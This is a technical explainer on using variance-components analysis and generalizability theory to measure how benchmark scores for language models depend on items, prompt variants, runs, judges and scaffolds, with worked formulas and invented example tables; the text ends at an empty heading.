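# Variance components and generalizability theory in language model evaluation

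## What a benchmark score depends on besides the model

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks on which researchers test language models. Each model usually gets one score, either the percentage of questions it got right or an average grade. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. The score also depends on how the evaluator ran the test. Researchers use variance-components analysis to estimate how much each part of the procedure contributes to the variation in scores. With generalizability theory, which came out of educational testing, they use those estimates to measure how consistent a score would be across different versions of the same test, and to plan the next test.

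### From question to percentage

GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is a convenient example because its prompts are simple. Each contains a question, four possible answers, and whatever text the evaluator adds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, uses GPQA-Diamond to explain the stages of an evaluation in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

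The score depends first on which questions the benchmark's builders picked. Each question or task is called an item, and these 198 items are one selection from all possible science questions. A different selection of equal quality would give the same model a somewhat different percentage.

A score also depends on the prompt, the text that the model receives. A template sets the instruction, the answer labels and the form of the reply. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries and found that each used a different template. EleutherAI's template includes an instruction to give the correct answer and ends with an invitation to think step by step. The one in OpenAI's simple-evals also includes a step-by-step instruction, but requires the last line of the reply to follow a set form. A library from the chip company Groq uses nearly the same wording without the step-by-step sentence, and OpenAI's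 code for its gpt-oss models puts the question first and the instruction last. Some libraries send no system message, a standing instruction that precedes the question, while Groq's sends one saying that the model is a helpful assistant.

An evaluator may also place a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, before the real one, and must choose how many to include, which ones, and in what order. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* notes that reordering them alone can change the ranking of models. A prompt variant is any one of the wordings, templates or few-shot sets that pose the same task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts two prompts as variants only if they keep the answer format and the level of reasoning constant. By that rule, a template that asks for step-by-step thinking and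 one that does not are different tests, and a difference between their scores reflects more than wording.

The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with assigned probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidate. The model always takes that candidate at zero but often takes others at higher values. A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, determines the draw. The four libraries have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A run is one sampled answer to one item under one prompt variant. Two runs with identical settings can differ, and the resulting variation in scores is called run noise. Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove run noise, because the computers running the model can introduce small differences.

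A benchmark score depends partly on how the answers are marked. For GPQA-Diamond, a short program searches the reply for a letter from A to D, and if it searches too narrowly, it will mark a correct answer wrong because of an unexpected layout. Essays, summaries and conversations have no such letter, so evaluators often use a judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output. Some judges are stricter than others. Judges also differ in which qualities they reward, so one may favor a particular model's answers more than another does.

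On benchmarks that take a model several steps, the score depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools and a sequence of calls. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model has to repair faults in real software, which means reading files, running programs and trying again. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in the set-up for tasks of this kind. The score can also depend on which company hosts the model. Several companies may serve the same openly published model, and Epoch AI found that some of them cut replies short or returned errors, which its test scored as failures.

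The evaluator scores each of the 198 answers as one or zero, averages the scores, and reports a percentage. Epoch AI says it runs such tests at the provider's default temperature, with a step-by-step prompt, no few-shot examples, and an empty system message. Those choices are sensible, but another careful evaluator could defend different ones. In generalizability theory, any feature of a measurement that could have been set differently is called a facet. Items, prompt variants, runs, judges and scaffolds are all facets.

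### Variance and standard error

Evaluators who report uncertainty usually report a standard error, which is based on the standard deviation of the item scores. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly, and each item is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The mean is 0.80, so each right answer lies 0.2 above it and each wrong answer 0.8 below. The variance is the average of the squared distances from the mean. The 80 right answers contribute 0.04 each and the 20 wrong answers 0.64 each, for a total of 16, or 0.16 per item. (Statisticians usually divide by 99 instead of 100, which barely changes the result.) The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.4, and describes how widely single item scores scatter.

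The standard error describes how far the mean itself is likely to be off:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation over items and *n* the number of items. Here it is 0.4 divided by 10, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the evaluator would report 80%, give or take 8 points. With 400 items and the same scatter the standard error falls to 2 points.

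The error in a benchmark score is usually defined relative to the average score over a very large, unseen population of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) takes this approach, treating the benchmark's items as a random draw from that population. The standard error then measures how much the score would vary if somebody drew *n* fresh items. It also includes run noise, at least when the model answers each item once, because chance variation in the answers adds to the scatter between items. Miller splits the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from the sampling of answers, with no part for the prompt, the judge or the scaffold.

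The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. Reading-comprehension benchmarks include several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several of them. For Anthropic models on DROP, a benchmark of this type, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. On RACE-H, which also groups its questions by passage, the correction was only about 10%. Evaluators can easily make this correction because they know which questions share a passage.

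### What more items cannot remove

A single prompt variant is harder to deal with. Suppose this model scores 3 points lower with the evaluator's template than its average over all the reasonable templates. Every item used that template, so the loss is in every item's expected score and therefore in the mean. The standard error doesn't reflect the loss, because it is calculated from the scatter around the mean, and subtracting the same amount from every score leaves that scatter unchanged.

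The table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes that prompt variants shift the whole score with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the items scatter as in the example above. Variances from independent sources add, so with 100 items the total variance is 16 from the items plus 9 from the prompt, or 25, and the true uncertainty is its square root, 5 points.

| Items | Usual standard error (points) | Standard error including the prompt (points) |
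|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

With 100 items, the usual error estimate is a little too small. With 10,000, it is about an eighth of what it should be, even though the score itself is somewhat more accurate. This calculation simplifies the effect of a template, which may help on some items and hurt on others. That uneven part of the effect averages out as items are added, while the part common to all items remains.

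Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three judges scored 4,676 of these comparisons under five prompt variants each. Messing took the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and prompt as the target, then built ordinary 95% intervals from one combination at a time. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for one judge and one prompt. That is not a problem for an evaluator who cares only about that judge and that prompt, but few leaderboard readers have such a narrow interest.

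An evaluator who used only one prompt cannot work out the size of the prompt effect from the scores afterwards. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls this "the problem of one". When a facet has only one condition, the data offer no comparison that would separate its effect from everything else. An evaluation needs at least two prompt variants to detect any prompt variation, and the same applies to judges and scaffolds.

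Comparing models under identical conditions removes only the errors that affect every model equally. A judge who marks every model half a point too low leaves the ranking unchanged, but a judge who marks down only one model can change it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that when a single judge scores everything, adding items, the usual response to a noisy evaluation, does not reduce the error from that judge's bias for or against particular models.

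Messing lists benchmarks, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, whose published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks. These intervals leave out variation from the choice of tasks, the prompt and the judge, and Messing advises reading them as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### Why a single noise figure is not enough

An evaluator could repeat the whole evaluation several times with everything varying at once and report the spread. That would give a more realistic error bar, but it would do little to show how to shrink it, because the total spread doesn't identify its source. For example, Epoch AI ran a gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond under different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Scores varied over about the same range when Epoch AI kept the implementation fixed, and with only 198 questions, the differences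 between settings were not statistically significant. A six-point spread could come from differences between prompts, which would call for more prompt variants, or from ordinary run noise, which would call for more runs.

Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a 1992 instructional module, gives an invented example in which an investigator wants to measure how well students write, and can vary the essay questions and the raters who mark the essays. If each student answers one question and one rater marks the answer, the total error variance is 0.39. Adding a second rater reduces it to 0.30, while adding a second question and keeping one rater reduces it to about 0.23. Both changes double the marking, but the extra question removes nearly twice as much error because students' results in this example depend more on which question they got than on who marked it. An investigator who knows how much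 each source contributes to the error (its variance component), and not only the total, can compare the two designs before recruiting anyone.

Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, separated the sources of variance in real data from linguistics. Teams of annotators had transcribed speech sounds in either coarse or fine detail, and their transcriptions often disagreed. Bayerl and Paul attributed 0.4% of the variance to differences between teams, 34% to the level of detail and 26% to which consonant the annotators were transcribing. Retraining all the teams, the usual remedy for disagreement, would have been a poor use of money because the teams differed so little. Bayerl and Paul instead recommended coarser transcription and extra training on the difficult consonants. The 34% is a rough figure because it comes from comparing only two levels of detail. The overall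 agreement score that annotation projects normally report would have shown that the transcriptions were unreliable, but not how much each source contributed.

The Stanford chapter applies the same reasoning to language models, where adding items does not fix disagreement among raters. It also notes that most of the instability is among models of similar ability, which change ranks from one evaluation to the next. Leaderboard readers usually care about those comparisons.

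### Where generalizability theory comes from

Educational testers faced these problems decades before language models existed. Their older framework, classical test theory, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term that covers everything that might disturb the score. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam (1972), in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, replaced that term with several, one for each source of error and each combination of sources. The book drew together research from the previous decade. According to Shavelson and Webb's review, *Generalizability Theory*, the first article on the theory appeared in 1963, though Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, say its origins could be traced to the 1920s. Most recent work on language models relies on the standard modern textbook, Brennan (2001), also titled *Generalizability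 Theory*.

Bayerl and Paul applied generalizability theory to text annotation in 2007. Applications to language models followed in 2025 and 2026, but they differ in what they measure. Anand points out that Messing, and Song and colleagues in 2025, treat the item as the object of measurement and ask how well a panel of judges can label it. That is the right question for someone who uses a language model to sort posts or flag unsafe replies. A benchmark is supposed to tell models apart, so Anand treats the models as the object of measurement, and judges and items as sources of error. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had taken the same approach some months earlier, with scaffolds and whole benchmarks as the facets, to find out whether a model's standing on safety tests would hold if either changed.

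## The crossed random-effects model and its reliability coefficients

To separate the sources of variation, an analyst needs scores from several models that answered the same items under the same prompt variants, preferably more than once. The crossed random-effects model then splits each score into contributions from the model, the item, the prompt variant, their combinations and chance. NCME's slides present the standard version, in which several raters score students' essays on several questions. The version below replaces students with language models, questions with items, and raters with prompt variants. An analyst could add judges or scaffolds in the same way.

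### A single score as a sum of effects

Write $X_{mipr}$ for the score of model *m* on item *i* under prompt variant *p* in run *r*. The equation is

$$X_{mipr} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_p + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mp} + \nu_{ip} + \nu_{mip} + \varepsilon_{r(mip)}$$

The grand mean μ is the average over all models, items, prompt variants and runs the evaluator wants to cover. Terms with one subscript are main effects, terms with two or three are interactions, and ε is run noise.

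Suppose the grand mean is 0.70 and one model averages 0.75 over all items and prompt variants, so its main effect is +0.05. Models answer a particular item correctly 90% of the time, so the item's effect is +0.20. The prompt variant lowers average accuracy by 2 points, so its effect is −0.02. Based on the main effects alone, this model should answer the item correctly with a probability of 0.93.

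The interactions lower that figure. This model is unusually bad at this item under any prompt, so its model × item effect is −0.25. This prompt variant suits it slightly better than it suits other models, so the model × prompt effect is +0.01. The wording makes this item harder for all models, so the item × prompt effect is −0.04. The three-way interaction, which is specific to this model on this item under this wording, is −0.05. The probability of a correct answer is now 0.60. Any one run scores 1 or 0, so the run noise is either +0.40 or −0.60.

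The equation treats each effect as a random draw from a distribution with mean zero, uncorrelated with the other effects. Each type of effect has its own distribution, and the variance of that distribution is its variance component. Because the effects are uncorrelated, the components add up to the variance of a single score. The table below lists invented components, which the rest of this section uses as an example. With right-or-wrong scoring and a mean accuracy of 0.70, their total is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.

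| Source | What varies | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Average accuracy of the models | 0.0025 | 1.2% |
| Item | Difficulty of the items for all models | 0.0800 | 38.1% |
| Prompt | Effect of a prompt variant on all models | 0.0004 | 0.2% |
| Model × item | Models' particular strengths and weaknesses | 0.0400 | 19.0% |
| Model × prompt | How well a prompt variant suits a model | 0.0006 | 0.3% |
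| Item × prompt | How a wording changes an item's difficulty | 0.0050 | 2.4% |
| Model × item × prompt | Effects found only in one full combination | 0.0215 | 10.2% |
| Run noise | Repeated answers under identical settings | 0.0600 | 28.6% |

Variances are in squared units, so their square roots, the standard deviations, are easier to interpret. In this example, the standard deviation is 5 points for the models' true averages, 2 points for the average effect of a prompt variant, and about 2.4 points for the model × prompt effect.

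The variance decomposition works for scores of 0 and 1 because it does not require a normal distribution. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the decomposition for models and items from the probability *P* that a given model answers a given item correctly. It is exact as long as models and items are sampled independently of each other. Run noise is then the average of *P*(1 − *P*), which is largest when a model gets an item right half the time and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

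Some analysts apply the equation to the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, do this for agent benchmarks, where a model works through multi-step tasks inside a scaffold. They argue that bell-curve approximations are especially misleading when models solve almost everything or almost nothing. The choice of scale affects what counts as an interaction. A prompt variant that adds 0.5 to every model's log-odds has no model × prompt interaction on that scale, but it raises one model from 50% to 62% and another from 95% to 97%. In percentage points, the variant's effect is partly a main effect and partly an interaction. Variance components estimated on one scale therefore cannot be used in formulas meant for the other.

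### Main effects and interactions

The worked table in the previous section showed the prompt's effect as a single shift in one model's score. With several models, that shift has two parts that affect a leaderboard very differently.

Suppose model A scores 74% with one template and 70% with another, while model B scores 71% and 67%. Both models score 4 points lower with the second template, so A leads by 3 points with either one. The template has only a main effect here, which cannot change the models' order because it shifts both scores equally. Now suppose B scores 69% with the first template and 73% with the second. Averaged over the two models, the templates are equally hard, so the template has no main effect. But each model does better with a different template, and this interaction changes their order: A leads by 5 points with the first template and trails by 3 with the second.

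Real prompts usually have both effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, compared 15 models under three prompts that ranged from generic to specific. On a measure of how closely an answer matches a reference text, the more specific prompts raised the average score by 0.028. An equal gain for every model would have left the ranking unchanged, but individual models moved by up to 10 places. The large moves were mostly in the middle of the ranking, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 can move a model past several others. Run noise may also account for some of these moves.

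The same reasoning applies to items. Item difficulty is the largest component in the invented set, but it does not affect the order of models that all answer the same items. The model × item interaction does affect the order, because a different sample of items would favour different models.

### Relative and absolute error

An evaluator reports an average over many scores. A model's universe score, $\mu + \nu_m$ in the equation above, is the average it would get over every acceptable item, prompt variant and run. Measurement error is the difference between the reported average and the universe score, and its size depends on how the evaluator will use the result.

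If the score itself has to be accurate, every term other than the model's main effect counts as error, and together these terms make up the absolute error. For example, a sample of easy items or a helpful prompt variant raises the score. If the scores only have to place models correctly relative to each other, effects that shift all models by the same amount cancel out. The item, prompt and item × prompt effects therefore drop out, and the remaining error terms, all of which involve the model, make up the relative error.

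The average of *n* independent draws has 1/*n* the variance of a single draw, so the analyst divides each variance component by the number of separate draws of that effect in the average. Suppose each model answers 200 items under each of 5 prompt variants, with one run per combination. Each model's 1,000 answers contain 1,000 draws of run noise and of the three-way interaction. They contain only 200 draws of the model × item effect, because that effect is the same for a given item under every prompt variant, and only 5 draws of the model × prompt effect.

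With $n_i$ items, $n_p$ prompt variants and $n_r$ runs per combination, the relative error variance is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mip}}{n_i n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_i n_p n_r}$$

and the absolute error variance adds the terms that all models share:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ip}}{n_i n_p}$$

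The next table applies both formulas to the invented components.

| Source | Component | Divided by | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model × item | 0.0400 | 200 | 0.000200 | 0.000200 |
| Model × prompt | 0.0006 | 5 | 0.000120 | 0.000120 |
| Model × item × prompt | 0.0215 | 1,000 | 0.000022 | 0.000022 |
| Run noise | 0.0600 | 1,000 | 0.000060 | 0.000060 |
| Item | 0.0800 | 200 | – | 0.000400 |
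| Prompt | 0.0004 | 5 | – | 0.000080 |
| Item × prompt | 0.0050 | 1,000 | – | 0.000005 |
| Total | | | 0.00040 | 0.00089 |
| Standard error | | | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |

In generalizability theory, a G study estimates the variance components, and a D study, such as this calculation, predicts the precision of a proposed design. A G study needs repeated runs to separate the three-way interaction from run noise. Separating them doesn't affect a D study of a single-run design, because both components are divided by the same number.

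### The two coefficients

A standard error of 2 points is small if the models differ by 20 points and large if they differ by one. The generalizability coefficient compares the relative error variance with the variance between models:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\delta} = \frac{0.0025}{0.0025 + 0.00040} = 0.86$$

The dependability coefficient does the same with absolute error:

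$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\Delta} = \frac{0.0025}{0.0025 + 0.00089} = 0.74$$

Both coefficients range from 0 to 1. The generalizability coefficient approximates the squared correlation between the reported scores and the universe scores. It also approximates the expected correlation between two separate evaluations of the same design, each with its own 200 items and 5 prompt variants. The dependability coefficient never exceeds the generalizability coefficient, because absolute error includes all of the relative error.

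The generalizability coefficient is appropriate for a leaderboard that only ranks models under a common procedure. The dependability coefficient matters when a score is interpreted as an absolute value. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), in which seven language models score the same texts, gives two examples of such uses, applying a fixed threshold and comparing magnitudes across studies that used different sets of models. A rule that a model must reach 75% on a benchmark before release would be a fixed threshold. The 3-point standard error would apply to that decision even if every candidate model had taken the same test.

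The coefficient is 0.86 even though differences between models made up only 1.2% of the variance in the first table, because the coefficient describes an average of 1,000 answers and the 1.2% describes a single answer. Confusingly, the Stanford chapter also calls the single-answer share a "generalizability coefficient", with item difficulty in the denominator. A model share of a few percent doesn't mean that a benchmark can't rank models. Anand measured shares of 4.1% to 4.5% for two widely used benchmarks with judges.

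Both coefficients also depend on which models the evaluator included. If the same test were given to a group of closely matched models, with a between-model variance of 0.0005 and the same error, the generalizability coefficient would fall from 0.86 to 0.55, even though the test would be just as precise. When Anand narrowed a comparison to ten current frontier models, differences between them accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of four sets of items. A coefficient from a leaderboard that mixes strong and weak models is therefore a poor guide to how well the same benchmark separates the leaders.

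For that reason it helps to report the error in points as well. Two models' errors both contribute to the gap between them, so the gap has twice the relative error variance. Anand uses this to calculate a minimum detectable difference, the gap that sampling error alone would exceed only about 5% of the time:

$$\text{MDD} \approx 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

The minimum detectable difference for the invented evaluation is 5.6 points. Two models drawn from this population, which has a standard deviation of 5 points, would often differ by less than that, even though the reliability coefficient is 0.86. The minimum detectable difference does not depend on the between-model variance, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen models. In Anand's data, the interval for the detectable difference was about 7% either way, while the interval for the between-model variance exceeded 100%.

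### Crossed and nested facets

Whether shared effects cancel depends on the design. Two facets are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when all models answer all items. One facet is nested in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Runs are always nested, since the first run on one item has nothing in common with the first run on the next, so the run-noise term has the subscript *r*(*mip*).

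Suppose each model in the hypothetical evaluation gets its own random set of 200 items. A model with an easy set then has an advantage over the others, so item difficulty becomes part of the relative error. The standard error for comparisons rises from 2.0 to 2.8 points, even though each model still answers 200 items. Absolute error stays at 3.0 points. According to NCME's slides, crossing items with the people tested never increases relative error and leaves absolute error unchanged.

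Prompt variants are nested in models when the scores being compared were published by developers who each used their own template. With 200 shared items and one template for all models, the invented variance components give a relative standard error of 3.5 points. With a different template for each model, the error rises to 4.0 points because the average effect of each template no longer cancels. The second figure assumes that developers pick templates at random. If each developer picks the template that gives its own model the best score, the comparison also has a bias that no variance formula can correct.

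Nesting can also help. NCME's example has three essay questions and two raters per essay. The generalizability coefficient rises from 0.74 when the same two raters mark everything to 0.76 when each question has its own pair, because a rater's partiality towards certain students then affects a third of the marks instead of all of them. An evaluator could likewise give each item a different prompt variant, the same one for every model. In the invented example, using 200 variants for 200 items would lower the relative standard error from 3.5 to 2.5 points with the same 200 answers per model. Writing 200 variants that pose the task equivalently may be difficult.

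Items are often nested in larger units, such as the subjects of an examination or the benchmarks on a combined leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues therefore add a benchmark facet, along with an interaction for models that do especially well on one benchmark. Their data are only partly crossed. The main dataset covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but only nine of the models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations of model and scaffold are missing. A shared effect cancels out of a comparison only if the models were tested under the same conditions in the same proportions, so some main effects can remain in the ranking on a partly crossed leaderboard.

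### Random and fixed facets

So far the example has treated items and prompt variants as random facets, meaning samples from larger sets to which the result should apply. A facet is fixed if its levels are the only ones of interest. Treating a facet as fixed rather than random changes the quantity the analyst is estimating, even though the data are the same.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalised this choice for items in AI 800-3, published in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, so items are fixed. Generalized accuracy is its performance across the broader universe of similar questions, so items are random. When NIST analysed 22 models, each model's estimates were about the same under both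 definitions, but the confidence intervals were wider for generalized accuracy because they also account for the selection of items. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

If the 200 items are fixed, every repetition of the evaluation uses the same items, so their difficulty causes no error. A model's particular strengths on those items become part of what the evaluator wants to know, so in the equation the averaged model × item variance moves from the error to the between-model variance. In the invented example, the between-model variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.0027 and the relative error variance falls from 0.00040 to 0.00020. The next table applies the same rule to the prompt variants, and every row refers to the same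 1,000 answers per model.

| Facets treated as random | Relative standard error | Generalizability coefficient | Absolute standard error | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items, prompt variants, runs | 2.0 points | 0.86 | 3.0 points | 0.74 |
| Prompt variants, runs | 1.4 points | 0.93 | 1.7 points | 0.90 |
| Items, runs | 1.7 points | 0.90 | 2.6 points | 0.79 |
| Runs only | 0.8 points | 0.98 | 0.8 points | 0.98 |

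The last row corresponds to the published intervals that count only repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks. A reliability of 0.98 means only that these models would get similar scores if somebody repeated the test with the same items and prompts. Fixing facets can make an evaluation look more reliable because it raises the coefficient without any new data.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) examines the inter-rater coefficient familiar from educational testing, which is the correlation between two raters' marks for answers to a single essay question. This coefficient treats the question as fixed. Some students write better on one question than on another, and this typically large variation is counted as a real difference between students instead of as error. This is the main reason the coefficient is usually high.

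Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much the choice can affect a ranking. They used scores for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, covering 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt variants. When they treated every combination of question and prompt variant as a separate observation, their confidence intervals gave each model a single rank. They point out that this result applies only to that set of questions and prompts. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The average differences between the models were identical in both analyses.

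Whether a facet is random or fixed depends on what the evaluator intends to claim. Messing treats items and prompt variants as random because another evaluator could have drawn others. He treats models and temperature as fixed because evaluators choose both deliberately. His intervals also allow for new judges, so they are too wide for anyone who cares only about the judges already on the panel. His nominal 95% intervals contained the average for a fixed panel 99% to 100% of the time.

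The analyst also has to choose the object of measurement. A company buying a model together with its scaffold wants to know how well the pair works, including any advantage the model gets from that scaffold. For someone comparing the underlying models, the same advantage is error. Hardy and colleagues calculated reliability for both purposes from the same agent evaluations, and it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Anyone who calls a benchmark reliable therefore needs to specify what it is supposed to rank and across which conditions.

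### The limit set by a single prompt variant

Model × prompt is only 0.3% of single-score variance in the invented example, but it can still matter because its contribution to error depends on its divisor, the number of prompt variants. With 200 items and one prompt variant, model × item contributes 0.00020 to the relative error variance, run noise 0.00030, and the three-way interaction 0.00011. Model × prompt is divided by one, so it contributes its full 0.00060, which is about half of the total and the largest source of error in the ranking.

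Adding items does not help with this component, because the number of items does not appear in its divisor.

| Items | Prompt variants | Relative standard error | Share due to model × prompt | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.7 points | 83% | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2.5 points | 96% | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.4 points | 100% | 0.81 |
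| 200 | 5 | 2.0 points | 30% | 0.86 |

The fourth row is a ceiling. As the number of items grows, every other term in the relative error shrinks to zero, which leaves

$$\lim_{n_i \to \infty} E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mp}/n_p}$$

With one prompt variant, this is 0.0025 divided by 0.0031, or 0.81. Five variants with 200 items give a higher value and require the same number of answers as one variant with 1,000 items.

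The same algebra applies to any facet with a single level. In Anand's ceiling for a benchmark with one judge, the judge takes the place of the prompt variant, and Hardy and colleagues prove the equivalent for scaffolds. On the agent benchmarks they studied, adding any number of similar tasks without changing the number of scaffolds would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.097.

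The invented model × prompt effect, with its standard deviation of 2.4 points, is smaller than the model × scaffold effect Messing found in real data. He counts scaffolds as a kind of prompt variant, and reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models and six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The model × scaffold effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models share one scaffold, this effect alone gives the gap between them a standard error of about 5 points, regardless of how many tasks they attempt. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

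## Estimating the components from evaluation data

Analysts have to estimate an evaluation's variance components from its scores. The oldest method uses mean squares and needs only arithmetic. Restricted maximum likelihood handles missing scores better, and Bayesian models can add outside information when data are scarce.

### Mean squares

Suppose an evaluator tests 6 models on a fixed benchmark under 5 prompt variants and runs each combination 4 times. Each run covers the whole benchmark and yields one percentage score, for 120 in all. Because the items are fixed, a model's strengths on these items count as part of its ability. The score variance then has four components: model, prompt, model × prompt interaction and run noise.

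A mean square measures how much a set of averages varies, on the scale of a single score. For the models, the analyst averages each model's 20 scores, calculates the variance of the six averages and multiplies it by 20. The calculation for the prompt variants is the same, but with 24 scores each. For the interaction, the analyst averages the scores in each of the 30 combinations and subtracts the value expected from the model's and the prompt variant's overall averages. The analyst then adds up the squares of the 30 remainders, multiplies the sum by 4, the number of runs per combination, and divides by the 20 degrees of freedom (5 × 4). The last mean square is the variance of the four runs within a combination, averaged over all 30 combinations.

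If models and prompt variants made no difference, all four mean squares would come out near the run-noise variance. Real effects raise them by known amounts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[MS_m] &= \sigma^2_\varepsilon + n_r\sigma^2_{mp} + n_p n_r\sigma^2_m \\
E[MS_p] &= \sigma^2_\varepsilon + n_r\sigma^2_{mp} + n_m n_r\sigma^2_p \\
E[MS_{mp}] &= \sigma^2_\varepsilon + n_r\sigma^2_{mp} \\
E[MS_\varepsilon] &= \sigma^2_\varepsilon
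\end{aligned}
$$

The analyst sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves the equations from the bottom line up. The table shows this calculation for invented data, in squared percentage points.

| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Component | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 point |
| Model × prompt | 9 | (9 − 1) / 4 | 2 | 1.4 points |
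| Prompt | 33 | (33 − 9) / 24 | 1 | 1.0 point |
| Model | 509 | (509 − 9) / 20 | 25 | 5.0 points |

The procedure extends to more facets, though the number of effects grows quickly. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses five factors, including patients, models and templates, and solves for 31 effects, starting from the highest-order interaction.

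### Noisy averages exaggerate the differences between models

The subtraction in the table's last row corrects an upward bias. The six model averages have a variance of 509/20, or 25.45, slightly more than the 25 estimated for the models themselves, because each average still contains some interaction and run noise. The excess is small because each average covers 20 scores. With one prompt variant and one run per model, the expected variance of the scores would be 28. If the true variance between models were 1, the expected variance under this single-run design would be 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation twice the true one.

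Stanford AIMS Lab demonstrates this bias in a simulation with abilities estimated on the log-odds scale. The true abilities had a variance of 1, and the variance of the estimated abilities was too large by the average of their squared standard errors. Subtracting that average removes the bias. The bias also shrinks as the benchmark gets longer, but more items would not remove the part of the bias that comes from using a single prompt variant.

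Other facets need the same correction. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a method for spreading judges across an evaluation, measures how far each judge's average lies from the overall average. It then subtracts the noise remaining in those averages from the variance between judges, because that noise would make equally strict judges appear to differ.

### What only repeated runs can separate

With one run per combination, the evaluator in the example would have 30 scores and could not calculate run-to-run variance. The interaction mean square would estimate the sum of interaction and run noise, which is 3, and the evaluator could not separate the two. The evaluator could still estimate the model and prompt components, because subtracting the interaction mean square removes both interaction and run noise.

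The division matters when deciding how many runs to do. With a single prompt variant, an analyst who treated the whole 3 as run noise would expect four runs to reduce that error variance to 0.75. It would fall only to 2.25, because repeated runs do not reduce the interaction variance of 2.

Single right-or-wrong answers have the same problem, because a model's particular weakness on an item can't be distinguished from an unlucky draw. In Stanford's simulation, the model × item estimate was badly inflated with one run per item and approached the true value only as the number of runs grew.

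Many researchers accept this limitation. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 automated essay scores, one for every combination of 300 students, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring heads. It can estimate 15 components, the last of which mixes the four-way interaction with error. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, a tutorial by Huebner, Skar and Huang with public data and R code, uses a study in which two raters marked 419 pupils' texts on eight scales. There, the highest-order interaction is also mixed with error.

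Evaluators also have to vary a facet across repetitions to estimate its variance component. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that having the same judge rescore the same answers does not measure how much the wording of its instructions matters. To measure that, an evaluator needs to repeat the scoring with several wordings.

### Negative estimates

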